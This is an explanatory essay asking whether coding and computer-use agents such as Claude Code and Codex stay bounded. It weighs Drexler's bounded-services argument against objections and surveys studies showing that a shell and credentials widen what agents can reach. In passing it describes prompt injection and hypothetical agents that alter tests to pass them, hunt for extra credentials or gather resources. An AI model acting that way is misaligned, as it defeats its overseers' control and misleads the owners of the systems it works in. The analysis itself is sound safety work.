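# Whether specialised coding and computer-use agents are really bounded

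## What are coding agents and computer-use agents?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs programs, sees the results and continues until it judges the task done. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer as a person does, by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The coding agents that appear most often below are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both AI companies also sell computer use, increasingly inside the same products.

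The names "coding agent" and "computer-use agent" suggest specialists, one for software and one for clicking through applications. Whether that speciality limits what they can do, even as far as copying themselves to another machine or obtaining computing power that nobody gave them, depends first on how their parts work.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how this works. Software converts the incoming text (the prompt) into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into words. A model can't do anything else on its own, such as open a file.

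The agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to list the files in a folder, and ordinary software called the harness carries it out. The harness sends the prompt to the model, runs any tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop stops when the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, and the prompt grows with each one. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness also has to keep the prompt within that limit, usually by replacing a long history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost when this happens.

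The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes a coding harness as a special case of an agent harness, with context, tools and feedback arranged for software work. Much of what makes an agent a coding agent is therefore in the ordinary software around the model.

The most important tool in that harness is the shell, a text interface through which a user or program can run any command the operating system permits. Bolin prints the definition of the shell tool that Codex offers to the model. Its one required input is the command to run, and nothing in the definition separates programming from other uses of a computer. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, an introduction for people who do not program, shows how much a shell can do in one line. One command replaces a phrase everywhere in a document, and another deletes everything in the user's personal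 folder without asking for confirmation.

A credential is a secret, such as a password or a key, that proves a user's identity to a computer system and gives access to an account. Programs usually read credentials from a file or a setting on the machine, rather than having a person type them. Anthropic tells developers to store the key for paid access to its models this way. A credential generally works for whoever presents it, so an agent that can read one can act as the account's owner.

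A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects from reaching other systems. Sandboxes vary in how much they cover. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Any other tools a user connects, such as a link to a company database, have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Fixing a failing test

Suppose a developer runs a small web shop, and one of its tests starts failing. A test is a short program that runs part of the main program and checks the answer. This one checks that the shop shows delivery dates in the customer's time zone. The developer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the test.

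1. The agent runs the test through the shell and reads the failure message. The test runs with the developer's own permissions, and if it writes sample orders to a database, the agent has now changed a database.
2. The agent searches the project and reads the files that deal with dates. The model runs on its maker's servers, so the harness sends the contents of those files over the internet. If one of them is a settings file with a password in it, the password goes along.
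3. The agent rewrites the function that formats the date so that it uses a time-zone library, a piece of published code that the shop has not needed before. Nothing outside the project's code changes.
4. The agent installs the library. A package manager, which is a program that fetches published code, contacts a public registry, downloads files that strangers wrote and puts them on the machine, in many cases running their installation scripts too. This touches the network and the disk, and it makes the shop depend on people the developer may never have heard of.
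5. The agent runs the test again and gets a different error: the library expects a date, and the shop's code hands it a piece of text. The strangers' code has now run with the developer's permissions.
6. The agent reads the error, adds a line that converts the text into a date and runs the test a third time. It passes.
7. If the developer asks for it, the agent sends the change to the server where the team keeps its shared copy. For this it uses the developer's stored credential, and at many companies a change on that server starts an automatic process that ends with a new version in front of customers.

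Only the edits in steps 3 and 6 stayed inside the code. The agent did nothing improper, and a human programmer would have worked in much the same way, because software work involves running programs, fetching things from the network and logging in to other machines. Anthropic's documentation says that the agent can use any command that the user could run, including package managers and system utilities.

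According to the same documentation, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo step 3. It has no such copy of a remote database or a live website, so changes there are harder to reverse and the developer has to rely on permission settings. In the manual setting, the agent asks before every edit and every shell command. In the automatic setting, the agent does not ask, and a classifier (a second program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) blocks what looks dangerous. Recent versions start in the automatic setting, so a developer who has changed nothing may well not be asked for approval at step 4.

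### Filling in a web form

A computer-use agent runs the same loop, but with screenshots instead of file contents. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes it in detail. Suppose a user wants to register for a conference. The harness takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call to left-click on the name box, giving its position in pixels from the top left corner, and the harness clicks there. The model then uses other actions, from a set of 17, to type the name, press Tab, scroll and so on. It can put several actions in one reply, and it usually ends with a new screenshot to check the results. Once the form looks complete, the agent submits it, reads the confirmation page and reports back.

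Nearly everything the agent used here belonged to someone else: the organiser's website, the organiser's list of participants and, if the form required a login, an account that only the user should be able to open. Anthropic's guide tells developers to put the user name and password for a login in the prompt, but warns that this raises the risk from prompt injection, which is text on a web page or in an image that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. Anthropic says Claude sometimes follows such text even when it conflicts with the user's instructions, and sometimes assumes a click worked without checking.

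Anthropic tells developers to run the whole desktop in a sandbox. This protects the user's own machine but has no effect on the form, which has already reached the organiser.

The guide's first worked example gives the model a shell and a text editor as well as a mouse and keyboard, and mentions that Claude typically uses them together. So the computer-use agent in Anthropic's introductory example has most of the tools of a coding agent.

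### From code completion to general computer work

The first widely used AI tools for programmers suggested the next few lines of code in the open file. The programmer decided whether to keep them and ran the result. Anthropic still defines Claude Code by contrasting it with such inline assistants, which see only the current file.

The ability to operate a screen came separately. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could look at a screenshot and return the position of a point in it. The developer Simon Willison noted at the time that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably, so they could not identify where to click. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Codex is used, says that OpenAI originally designed it for software development.

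Later descriptions were broader. Anthropic had packaged the harness of Claude Code as a software development kit (SDK), called the Claude Code SDK, so that other companies could build agents on it. It then renamed the kit the Claude Agent SDK, but kept the harness that programmers were already using. Morph's *Claude Agent SDK* (2026), a software vendor's guide, dates the change of name to September 2025. Anthropic attributes the new name to the kit's "broader capabilities for building AI agents beyond coding tasks". Its documentation from that autumn suggests assistants that review contracts, analyse financial reports and answer customers, alongside agents that review code.

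In the January 2026 Transformer article *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim describes using Claude Code with no coding experience. Over two weeks, he had it go through his bank statements and invoices and draft his tax filing. When he asked for theatre tickets, it checked his calendar and the theatre's website and picked a date when he was free and seats were available. It also reformatted spreadsheets, planned a holiday and built small automations that he expected to save his team about half a day of work a week. Hashim argues that a system that can write and run code can do these tasks because they all happen through software. On this view, whether an agent can do a task depends on whether a person could do it digitally.

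Hashim reports that the tax draft was entirely right, but he does not say who checked it, and the whole account is one enthusiastic user's record of what went well. He compares the agent to a clever person on the first day of a job, and he thought that having to work in a terminal, where users type commands, would keep most people away. For the tickets, he also had to add an extension that let Claude Code control his browser. The list of tasks is still informative about what a coding agent can reach, even if some of them went less smoothly than he remembers, because the agent had read his bank statements and his calendar.

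A month later, OpenAI made the broader claim explicitly in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which says the new model turned Codex from an agent that writes and reviews code into one that can do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". This is marketing, so it is weak evidence of what the product can do, and the announcement's own figures show the model scoring below people on a benchmark of desktop tasks. It is better evidence of what OpenAI was building. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) included a section headed "Extending Codex beyond coding". It reported that Codex could now see, click and type in any application on a Mac, and could schedule work for itself days or weeks ahead. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described using Codex to run shared office agents that write reports and answer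 messages.

Customers seem to have accepted this. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual users who are not developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025, a multiple that largely reflects how few of them there must have been at the start. All these figures come from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) stressed in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, and the study by Johnston and colleagues lists the company as an affiliation for all six authors. The figures also count people and requests, so they are little evidence of how often the agents did the work correctly.

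In the second half of 2026 the separate products started to merge. Anthropic had launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January. OpenAI responded in July with ChatGPT Work, which The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* described as a combination of the chatbot and Codex. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that the agent can stay with a project for hours and can click, type and move files across a user's applications. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that an earlier OpenAI browser agent had tended to stop after a few minutes when the magazine tried it. OpenAI now said it had solved that problem.

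Anthropic went further in September and stopped separating chat from work, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. Vonk (2026), a practitioner who had kept a table of which Anthropic product to use for what, found in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that two of the table's three columns had merged. The user now types a request, and the model determines whether it calls for a short answer or a job that runs for an hour. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*, OpenAI told users in November that it would also bring Work into ordinary chat, while Codex stays a separate part of the desktop application. The coding label remains there mainly as the name of a view that suits programmers.

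The most general of these products are OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026 that run all the time and act without a prompt from the user. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported in December that each dot gets its own cloud computer for work on the web. With the user's permission, it signs in to websites with credentials from a password manager. In the United States, it can also pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment. OpenAI planned to give each dot an email address next.

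## What does it mean for an AI service to be bounded?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could come as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. An assistant that runs all day on its own cloud computer is very different from the AI he recommended a few years before such products existed. Some of his expectations now look wrong, but he also described the conditions under which a narrow system stays narrow, and we can check coding agents against these conditions.

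### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler proposed starting from the work that people want done. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation program receives a sentence, returns its translation and stops. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time instead pictured an advanced AI as a single agent that pursues a goal in the world, which Drexler thought borrowed too much from human minds.

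A collection of such services could still do everything people want from AI without any one of them having to be general, because some would build new services. Drexler counted AI research itself among the jobs they could take over. He expected that developers would, or easily could, build largely separate systems for translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking.

Developers would describe each job by its purpose, its scope of action, the resources it may use and the side effects they will tolerate. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Describing a job doesn't confine a system to it, though, so most of the argument concerns what would keep the system within those limits.

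Boundedness is partly a matter of ability. Drexler accepts that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, but he argues that we can still know roughly what it contains from what went into it and what its developers trained it to do. The exact limits of its abilities may be unclear, but abilities far from its task will be "reliably absent". His examples are a vision system that won't be able to prove theorems and a translation system that won't be able to guide a vehicle.

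Operators can also set limits at a system's boundaries without understanding how it works inside. No system can perform a task that requires information it lacks, and one component can't pass another information it doesn't have, even if the two communicate in a code that people can't read. Digital memory is physically separate from the processor, so an operator can have a system do one job after another without retaining anything between them. Drexler claims these limits hold at any level of intelligence.

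Training pressure can also keep an AI service bounded, Drexler argues, though people often assume that harder optimisation makes an AI system more dangerous. If developers select for quality and low cost on one task, abilities that don't serve the task are a waste and tend to disappear, just as a good race car has no room for a load of passengers. Making plans also takes computing time, so the well-optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

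This last step requires the objective to be limited in space, time and scope, and the training to penalise resource use and unwanted side effects. Drexler gives an example of what happens otherwise, which he heard from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. A machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued more generally that a capable agent is likely to try to stay in existence, get smarter and acquire resources, because these help with a very wide range of goals. Drexler replies that they help only with goals that extend far into the future. Acquiring a data centre would be a waste of effort for a system whose goal is to translate the sentence it has been given.

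Drexler allows a bounded system to have broad knowledge. Google's 2016 translation software learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version handled twelve language pairs. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning as well as grammar. A better translator would need to know about history, chemistry and sport, but it would still only produce translations. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks work like this. He also warns that the same broad understanding would be very dangerous if an autonomous, profit-maximising corporation had it.

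Drexler's report has a section on the risks of AI services. People could use them to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly. Several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and Drexler sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks that flexible action in "the world of human information" carries risks that a theorem prover doesn't. His most vivid example is a system that learns by trial and reward, can read and write on the internet, can call on other AI services, and has the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might find that manipulating the news or crashing a power grid is profitable. Coding agents now have roughly the same tools as this system, though not the same objective.

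### Five things that "bounded" can mean

Drexler uses the word for several properties at once. For a translation program this does no harm, because the program has all of them. For a coding agent it is confusing, and it helps to separate five bounds:

- A bound on the task limits what someone asks the system to do.
- A bound on competence limits what the system is able to do well.
- A bound on the action space limits what the system could bring about with its tools and access, whether or not it has the skill or inclination.
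- A bound on the objective limits what the system's behaviour actually aims at, which may differ from what the user asked for.
- A bound on access and resources limits the files, networks, credentials, money and machines that the system can use.

Access and action space are closely connected, since an agent that receives a new password can do more with the same tools. But the developer of the harness usually chooses the tools, while the customer decides which accounts and machines to connect.

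Four systems show how these bounds come apart.

| System | Task | Competence | Action space | Objective | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Choose a move | Chess only | Output a move | Win this game | Processor time and memory |
| Dedicated translation system | Translate a text | Translation, with broad knowledge behind it | Output text | Match a good translation | The text it receives |
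| Banking assistant with fixed functions | Answer a customer | Broad | Output text and call a few functions | Shaped by training, hard to check | What the bank connects |
| Coding agent | Change a program | Broad | Run any command the operating system permits | Shaped by training, hard to check | What the developer can reach |

An ordinary chess engine has all five bounds and plays far better than any person, so a bounded system can be very skilled at its task. Minsky's imaginary machine has the same task, but its objective and access have no limit, and the narrowness of chess does nothing to contain it.

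If a developer replaces the translation system with a general language model and tells it to translate, the system's competence is no longer bounded, because the model can also write a poem or a program. Very little else changes if the surrounding software still only passes text in and out. A person might act on a harmful text, but the system can't act on anything itself.

Suppose a bank puts a general model behind a chat window, and the harness gives it three functions: show the balance, list recent payments and block a lost card. The model may be able to write software, but the harness can't run it. A customer who gets the model to ignore its instructions can make it produce strange text or block a card. The assistant is bounded because it has only these functions, and it would stay bounded if the bank switched to a much more capable model.

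That holds only if the bank's engineers are careful about access. Suppose the harness logs in to the bank's database with a credential that gives access to every account. As long as ordinary code restricts each function to the logged-in customer, the action space stays small. If the model fills in the account number instead, a confused or manipulated model can show one customer another's payments, even though the task, the model and the number of functions are the same.

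The coding agent that repaired a delivery-date test had a task about as narrow as the bank's, and it could run on the same model. But it had a shell and the developer's permissions, so its action space was far wider. Its objective was also less clear than the task suggests. The developer wanted correct dates, while an agent whose training rewarded passing tests might aim to make the test pass. Usually the same fix achieves both, but when the easiest way to pass the test is to change it, the agent might do that and leave the dates wrong.

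### The argument that the specialism is no bound

The case against calling coding agents and computer-use agents bounded has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Running code and controlling a computer open a wide action space.
2. The skill that software work requires also serves many other tasks.
3. A narrow assignment does not keep an agent's conduct narrow.
4. Deployment gives the agent the access it needs to act widely.
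5. Therefore, specialising in software or computer operation does not bound what such an agent does.

If all four premises are true, specialising an agent bounds only its task, and a task is just a request. A coding agent may still be bounded in every way that matters if it runs on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. But according to this argument, the isolation is what bounds it, and calling it a coding agent adds no further bound.

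An agent that did ordinary software work well through a few fixed operations, such as editing named files and running approved tests, could refute the premise about the action space. It would have to work without a general shell or network access, and programmers would have to find it as useful as current products. The wide action space would then be a habit of product design rather than a requirement of the work. The delivery-date repair suggests that such an agent would be difficult to build, because even that small job involved fetching a library. Locking down a shell for one particular project wouldn't refute the premise, because the limit would come from restrictions the company had added.

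The premise about skill directly contradicts Drexler's "reliably absent". It would be false if agents that are good at software were poor at other work of similar difficulty, and if more training on code left their other abilities unchanged. It could also be partly false. An agent might handle spreadsheets and tax forms easily but be unable to run a business or keep a copy of itself working on somebody else's machine. Its specialism would then still limit it in the cases that people worry about most.

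A million sessions in which an agent did only its job would be weak evidence against the premise about conduct if the agent never had anything to gain by going further. Refuting the premise would require showing that capable agents with broad tool access reliably stop and report back when they can get past an obstacle only by overstepping the assignment. Even then, specialisation would not prevent misuse, since a person with bad intentions could assign a harmful task.

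The premise about access depends on how customers deploy their coding agents, so a good survey could settle it. It would be false if most companies ran the agents on isolated machines, without stored credentials or a connection to live systems. People can also make it false by changing how they deploy the agents, which requires no new discoveries about AI.

The premises support each other less than one might think. A highly skilled agent without access can't do much, and an unskilled one with full access will mostly cause accidents. If the premise about conduct fails, a coding agent is like an honest contractor who has a master key but opens only the doors his job requires. Many people would be satisfied with that, but they would be relying on his character, because he could still open every door in the building.

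### Would companies keep AI services narrow?

Even if bounded services are possible, companies may have good reasons to build something else. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), within days of Drexler's report. He agreed that AI services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he thought a collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

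Ngo's first reason was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He didn't object to modules in general, but he doubted that modules with roles people can specify, or even understand, would match ones that a system learns for itself, since systems that learned a whole task from end to end were already beating hand-designed ones. Drexler's argument needs modules with roles people can specify. If any module counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a dangerous person would be a collection of harmless services.

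Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, it's cheaper to build those faculties once than separately for each service, and cheaper still if the resulting system can learn a new task without retraining.

On this point, the evidence since 2019 supports Ngo. The companies now use the same models for chat, office work and programming. He was less accurate about how this would happen. He gave weight to the idea that general ability would come from training agents in simulated worlds, but language models acquired much of theirs from text.

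Ngo's other objection concerns the overseer needed to choose among the services, combine them for new tasks and check the results. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work for very long periods, and Ngo saw no obvious way to train it to stay bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the bounded services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete. A coding agent is already a small overseer of this kind, because it decides how to use bounded programs such as test runners and package managers.

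Ngo also expected people to drop out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. The remaining system might then get an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than others.

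The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more general argument about the same pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI only computes and advises, and a person approves and carries out every action. An agent AI acts by itself. Some people had proposed tool AIs as a way to get the benefits of very intelligent systems without the danger. Gwern argues that they will be less efficient, less valuable and less intelligent than agents. His reason is that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system uses the results of its actions to learn which actions to choose. A system that can act, and can improve how it learns, should therefore beat one that can only answer.

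The commercial claim has held up very well for programming tools, which began as code completion and now act by themselves. The claim about intelligence is more doubtful. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting existing text, which is about as close to a pure tool as training gets. But running the predictor in a loop with access to a shell was enough to turn it into an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers would like. Customer demand doesn't establish this, because customers can want an agent that takes more steps without wanting one that is harder to stop. Experiments are needed to find out whether they get both.

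Commercial pressure also varies with the job. A bank that must pay for every wrong transfer has a good reason to limit its assistant to three functions, however capable the model is. Programmers gain much more from a general tool, so a narrow service is probably less likely to survive in coding than in most other jobs.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler returned to his report in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. He thought its general framework fitted the new situation quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, answer medical questions and write code. He took this as support for a different principle, that general ability makes specialisation easier. A developer can fit a general model to a role with further training and instructions. He admitted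 that the resulting focus was flawed, but still considered it bounded.

This change moves the bound from a system's competence to its objective, where it is much harder to check. In the 2019 version, a translation system can't guide a vehicle because it lacks the ability. In the 2023 version, a model has a good deal of unrelated ability that training and instructions keep it from using. The limits that operators set at a system's boundaries are unaffected, but keeping the system bounded now depends more on them.

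Drexler also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He acknowledged that a language model could play an AI with a bounded goal or one that proposes to conquer the world, depending on the prompt, and that playing such a role can amount to being such a system. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a well-organised group of task-focused ones, and he expected the main threat to come from people who use AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

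Two years later, Drexler (2025) turned to motives in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He starts from the fact that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, which has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. AI has a different origin, so we should expect different things from it by default. The idea goes back to the 2019 report, which notes that an organism must continue to exist, have general life skills and act in the world. An engineered system can succeed without any of these, as long as it is good at what its makers wanted it for.

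The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who cites Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. He contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which are fixed drives that apply in every situation and come with an impulse towards self-preservation, with those of computer systems, which are short-sighted, narrow and dependent on context. He adds that a model will never do anything if nobody asks it a question. This is true of a chatbot, but OpenAI's dots act without a prompt from the user. An ordinary timer can also start a program, so this doesn't show that dots want something, but it does mean that waiting for a question is no longer much of a limit.

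*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) presents the opposite view. It is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. A system wants something in this sense if it keeps steering towards a result when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. The post describes its point as vague and almost tautological. The point is hard to deny, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle won't finish a job that takes a week. It also bears on the "bounded times" in Drexler's definition, now that companies advertise agents that work for hours and schedule their own work for weeks ahead.

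Drexler and MIRI may both be right about coding agents. An agent can be persistent within a job and have no goals that outlast it. That would ease worries about lasting ambitions, such as a drive to survive or to gather resources for their own sake, but it would not refute the premise about conduct, because an agent can overstep without any lasting ambition. If a missing permission keeps it from passing a test, looking for another credential is a way to finish the job, just as Minsky's machine gathers resources for one game of chess. Drexler's remedy was to penalise resource use and side effects in training, and a developer who rewards only passing the test leaves out those penalties.

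## What can an agent do once it can run code or operate a computer?

The banking assistant with three fixed functions couldn't move money. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a more useful one, whose four functions read a balance, withdraw money, deposit it and transfer it. Each function contains checks that stop prohibited transactions and wrong calculations. A coding agent doesn't depend on a fixed list of functions, because it writes its own scripts as it works. According to the first premise of the case against boundedness, this makes a large difference to what the agent can bring about.

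### Four functions or a shell

Suppose one agent uses the bank's transfer function, which checks that the customer owns the account, that the account has enough money and that the day's transfers stay under €1,000. A second agent, running on the same model, does the same job with a shell and a password that lets it read and change every record in the bank's database.

| Outcome | Four functions with checks | Shell and database password |
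|---|---|---|
| Show the customer's balance | Yes | Yes |
| Send the customer's money to the wrong person | Yes, up to €1,000 a day | Yes |
| Record a transfer above the limit | No | Yes |
| Read other customers' accounts | No | Yes |
| Change or delete past records | No | Yes |
| Leave a program running after the conversation ends | No | Yes |
| Copy the records to another machine | No | If the network allows it |
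| Make another bank accept a payment | Through the transfer function | If the payment network accepts it |
| Learn a key that the bank keeps on separate hardware | No | No |

Someone who deceives the first agent can get it to send a customer's savings to a stranger, €1,000 at a time. But the bank's engineers could have worked out in advance what its four functions can do. They couldn't do the same for the second agent, because its possible actions include every program it might write.

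The second agent has limits too. A balance in the database is only the bank's record of what it owes a customer, so raising the number doesn't bring in money. A payment to another bank has to go through a payment network with its own rules and credentials. The bank will also probably discover an invented balance when it reconciles its books.

### Where the limit lies

To state the difference more formally, let T be a fixed list of tools, and let K be the credentials and network connections available to an agent. An interpreter is software, such as a shell, that runs whatever program it receives.

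- R(T) is the set of outcomes an agent can reach by calling the tools in T, in any order and any number of times, as long as each tool's checks let the call through.
- R(K) is the set of outcomes an agent with an interpreter can reach by sending requests to the surrounding systems, as long as those systems accept them from a program with K.

A tool is a program that sends requests. If the tools in T also use K, an agent with an interpreter can write its own version of each one, so everything in R(T) is also in R(K). The two sets are the same only if the surrounding systems enforce every check that the tools contain. In our bank, the sets differ because the €1,000 limit is in the transfer function, not the database.

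An agent with a fixed list of tools can only combine the calls its designers provided, whereas one with an interpreter can build new tools, and its limit is then what the surrounding systems will accept. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), a study of agents that search digital models of buildings, says that ready-made tools then become "performance boosters rather than requirements". Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, describe the same change as a security problem, because the boundaries that a tool's declared format used to enforce now depend on code the model has just written.

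The software an agent operates often accepts actions that its owners don't want. Ivanov and colleagues set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used business program, and gave an agent only a shell, the database credentials and a few examples of how Odoo organises its data. The software rejected malformed entries but didn't flag decisions that broke company policy. When the policy was to order only from American vendors, the agent chose vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the records included each vendor's country. The agent made a mistake rather than trying to get round the rule. But many business systems rely on their users to follow such rules, so an agent with direct access can break them without being stopped.

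K can also grow, for instance when an agent finds a password in a settings file. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that we should judge access control partly by how well it limits this spread of rights while still letting people share the access they need to work together. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) therefore distinguish the current bounds on what a program can do from its eventual bounds. For a coding agent, the eventual bounds matter more and are much harder to work out.

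### Do agents work better when they act through code?

Developers had a practical reason to give agents an interpreter, because a single program can make many tool calls. In early 2024, most agents requested a tool by filling in a fixed format, often JSON, which is plain text that lists named fields and their values. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design called CodeAct, in which the agent writes a short Python program that calls tools as functions. An agent that makes one request at a time needs thirty requests to compare the prices of thirty products, whereas a CodeAct agent can write a loop that looks up all thirty and prints the cheapest.

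Wang and colleagues compared code, JSON and plain text as formats for tool calls on 17 models. When a task needed one tool call, code did about as well as the other formats or better for most models. They also wrote 82 harder tasks, on subjects such as finance and travel planning, that usually required several calls to several tools. Code came first on these tasks for 12 of the 17 models, counting two ties in which all three formats did equally badly. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON.

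Later papers, including the one by Ivanov and colleagues, quote that gap as a "20% higher success rate". It's a difference in percentage points for one strong model, and the average gap was smaller. One early Claude model did 11 points worse with code than with JSON.

All of those models are now obsolete, but later experiments found similar, though smaller, gains. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, by at most 10.6 points. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did 20 to 27 points worse with code, because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their longer scripts failed to run. Patel and colleagues see this as a weakness of older generations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini is seven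 months newer than GPT-5, which didn't have the problem. Code also helped with very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out when it had to make about 70 JSON calls at once, but it made all 100 calls when it could write a script.

For *Beyond Plain MCP*, the independent researcher Rai (2026) published his analysis plan and then tested three smaller models that anyone can download. Code raised the success rate by 13 percentage points for one model and 19 for another, with no clear gain for the third. The effect depended heavily on whether the agent knew what each tool would return. Without that information, two of the three models did worse with code than with ordinary tool calls, and one of them succeeded only 16% of the time, down from 36%.

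Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code and Codex. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with mainly a shell, or with a single tool that runs code. The success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Yang and colleagues note that most of Claude Code's built-in file tools duplicate what a shell can do, so removing them hardly limits what the agent can do. Because all three versions could run programs, a fourth version that couldn't would have been a better test of the premise.

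The comparisons between code and JSON measure how well models use a given set of tools, not how much the models can reach. In the PwC experiment, the functions didn't contact any outside service. The studies do explain why developers give models interpreters so readily, since for most recent models this causes little loss of accuracy and often saves money.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring reach in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They work for ServiceNow, which sells software for running help desks and other internal company services. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, including ServiceNow's own. Some agents had a fixed list of tools for the platform, some had a browser and some had a shell. Across four models, the agents with fixed lists completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, those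 with a browser 69% to 80% and those with a shell 73% to 79%.

Much of the gap came from tools missing from the lists. The ServiceNow list had 83 tools, but none could order an item from the company catalogue or change a record of computer hardware. Missing tools like these made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible for agents limited to the list. Even on tasks that all the agents had the tools to do, those with fixed lists completed only 52% to 60%, against 73% to 79% for those with a shell. A tool for creating a record might fill in only a few of the platform's fields. Bechard and colleagues used lists that other developers had published, so a company that built its own could probably do better.

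They then replaced the list with a single tool that could send any request to the platform, with the credential attached automatically. This agent had no shell or files, yet it did slightly better than the shell agent with both models tested (73.5% against 72.7%, and 79.2% against 78.7%). This counts against a strong version of the premise, because an agent that can't run programs can apparently be as useful as a coding agent for office work on one platform. It can still do whatever its credential allows on that platform, but it can't act on anything else.

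The shell agents also used little of their action space. In the ServiceNow runs that Bechard and colleagues analysed in detail, 97.3% of the commands were web requests to the platform. This did not make the action space any narrower, but it suggests that agents may leave most of a wide action space unused.

On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with a fixed list of 83 tools obtained data that none of them offered. It created a small program on the platform's server and ran it there, so the list evidently included a way to run code. A fixed list bounds an agent only if none of its tools can run code the agent writes, and checking that means examining every tool. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the credential matters more than the command line, because an agent allowed to run even one command for sending requests can do everything the platform permits with that credential.

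### The route through screen, mouse and keyboard

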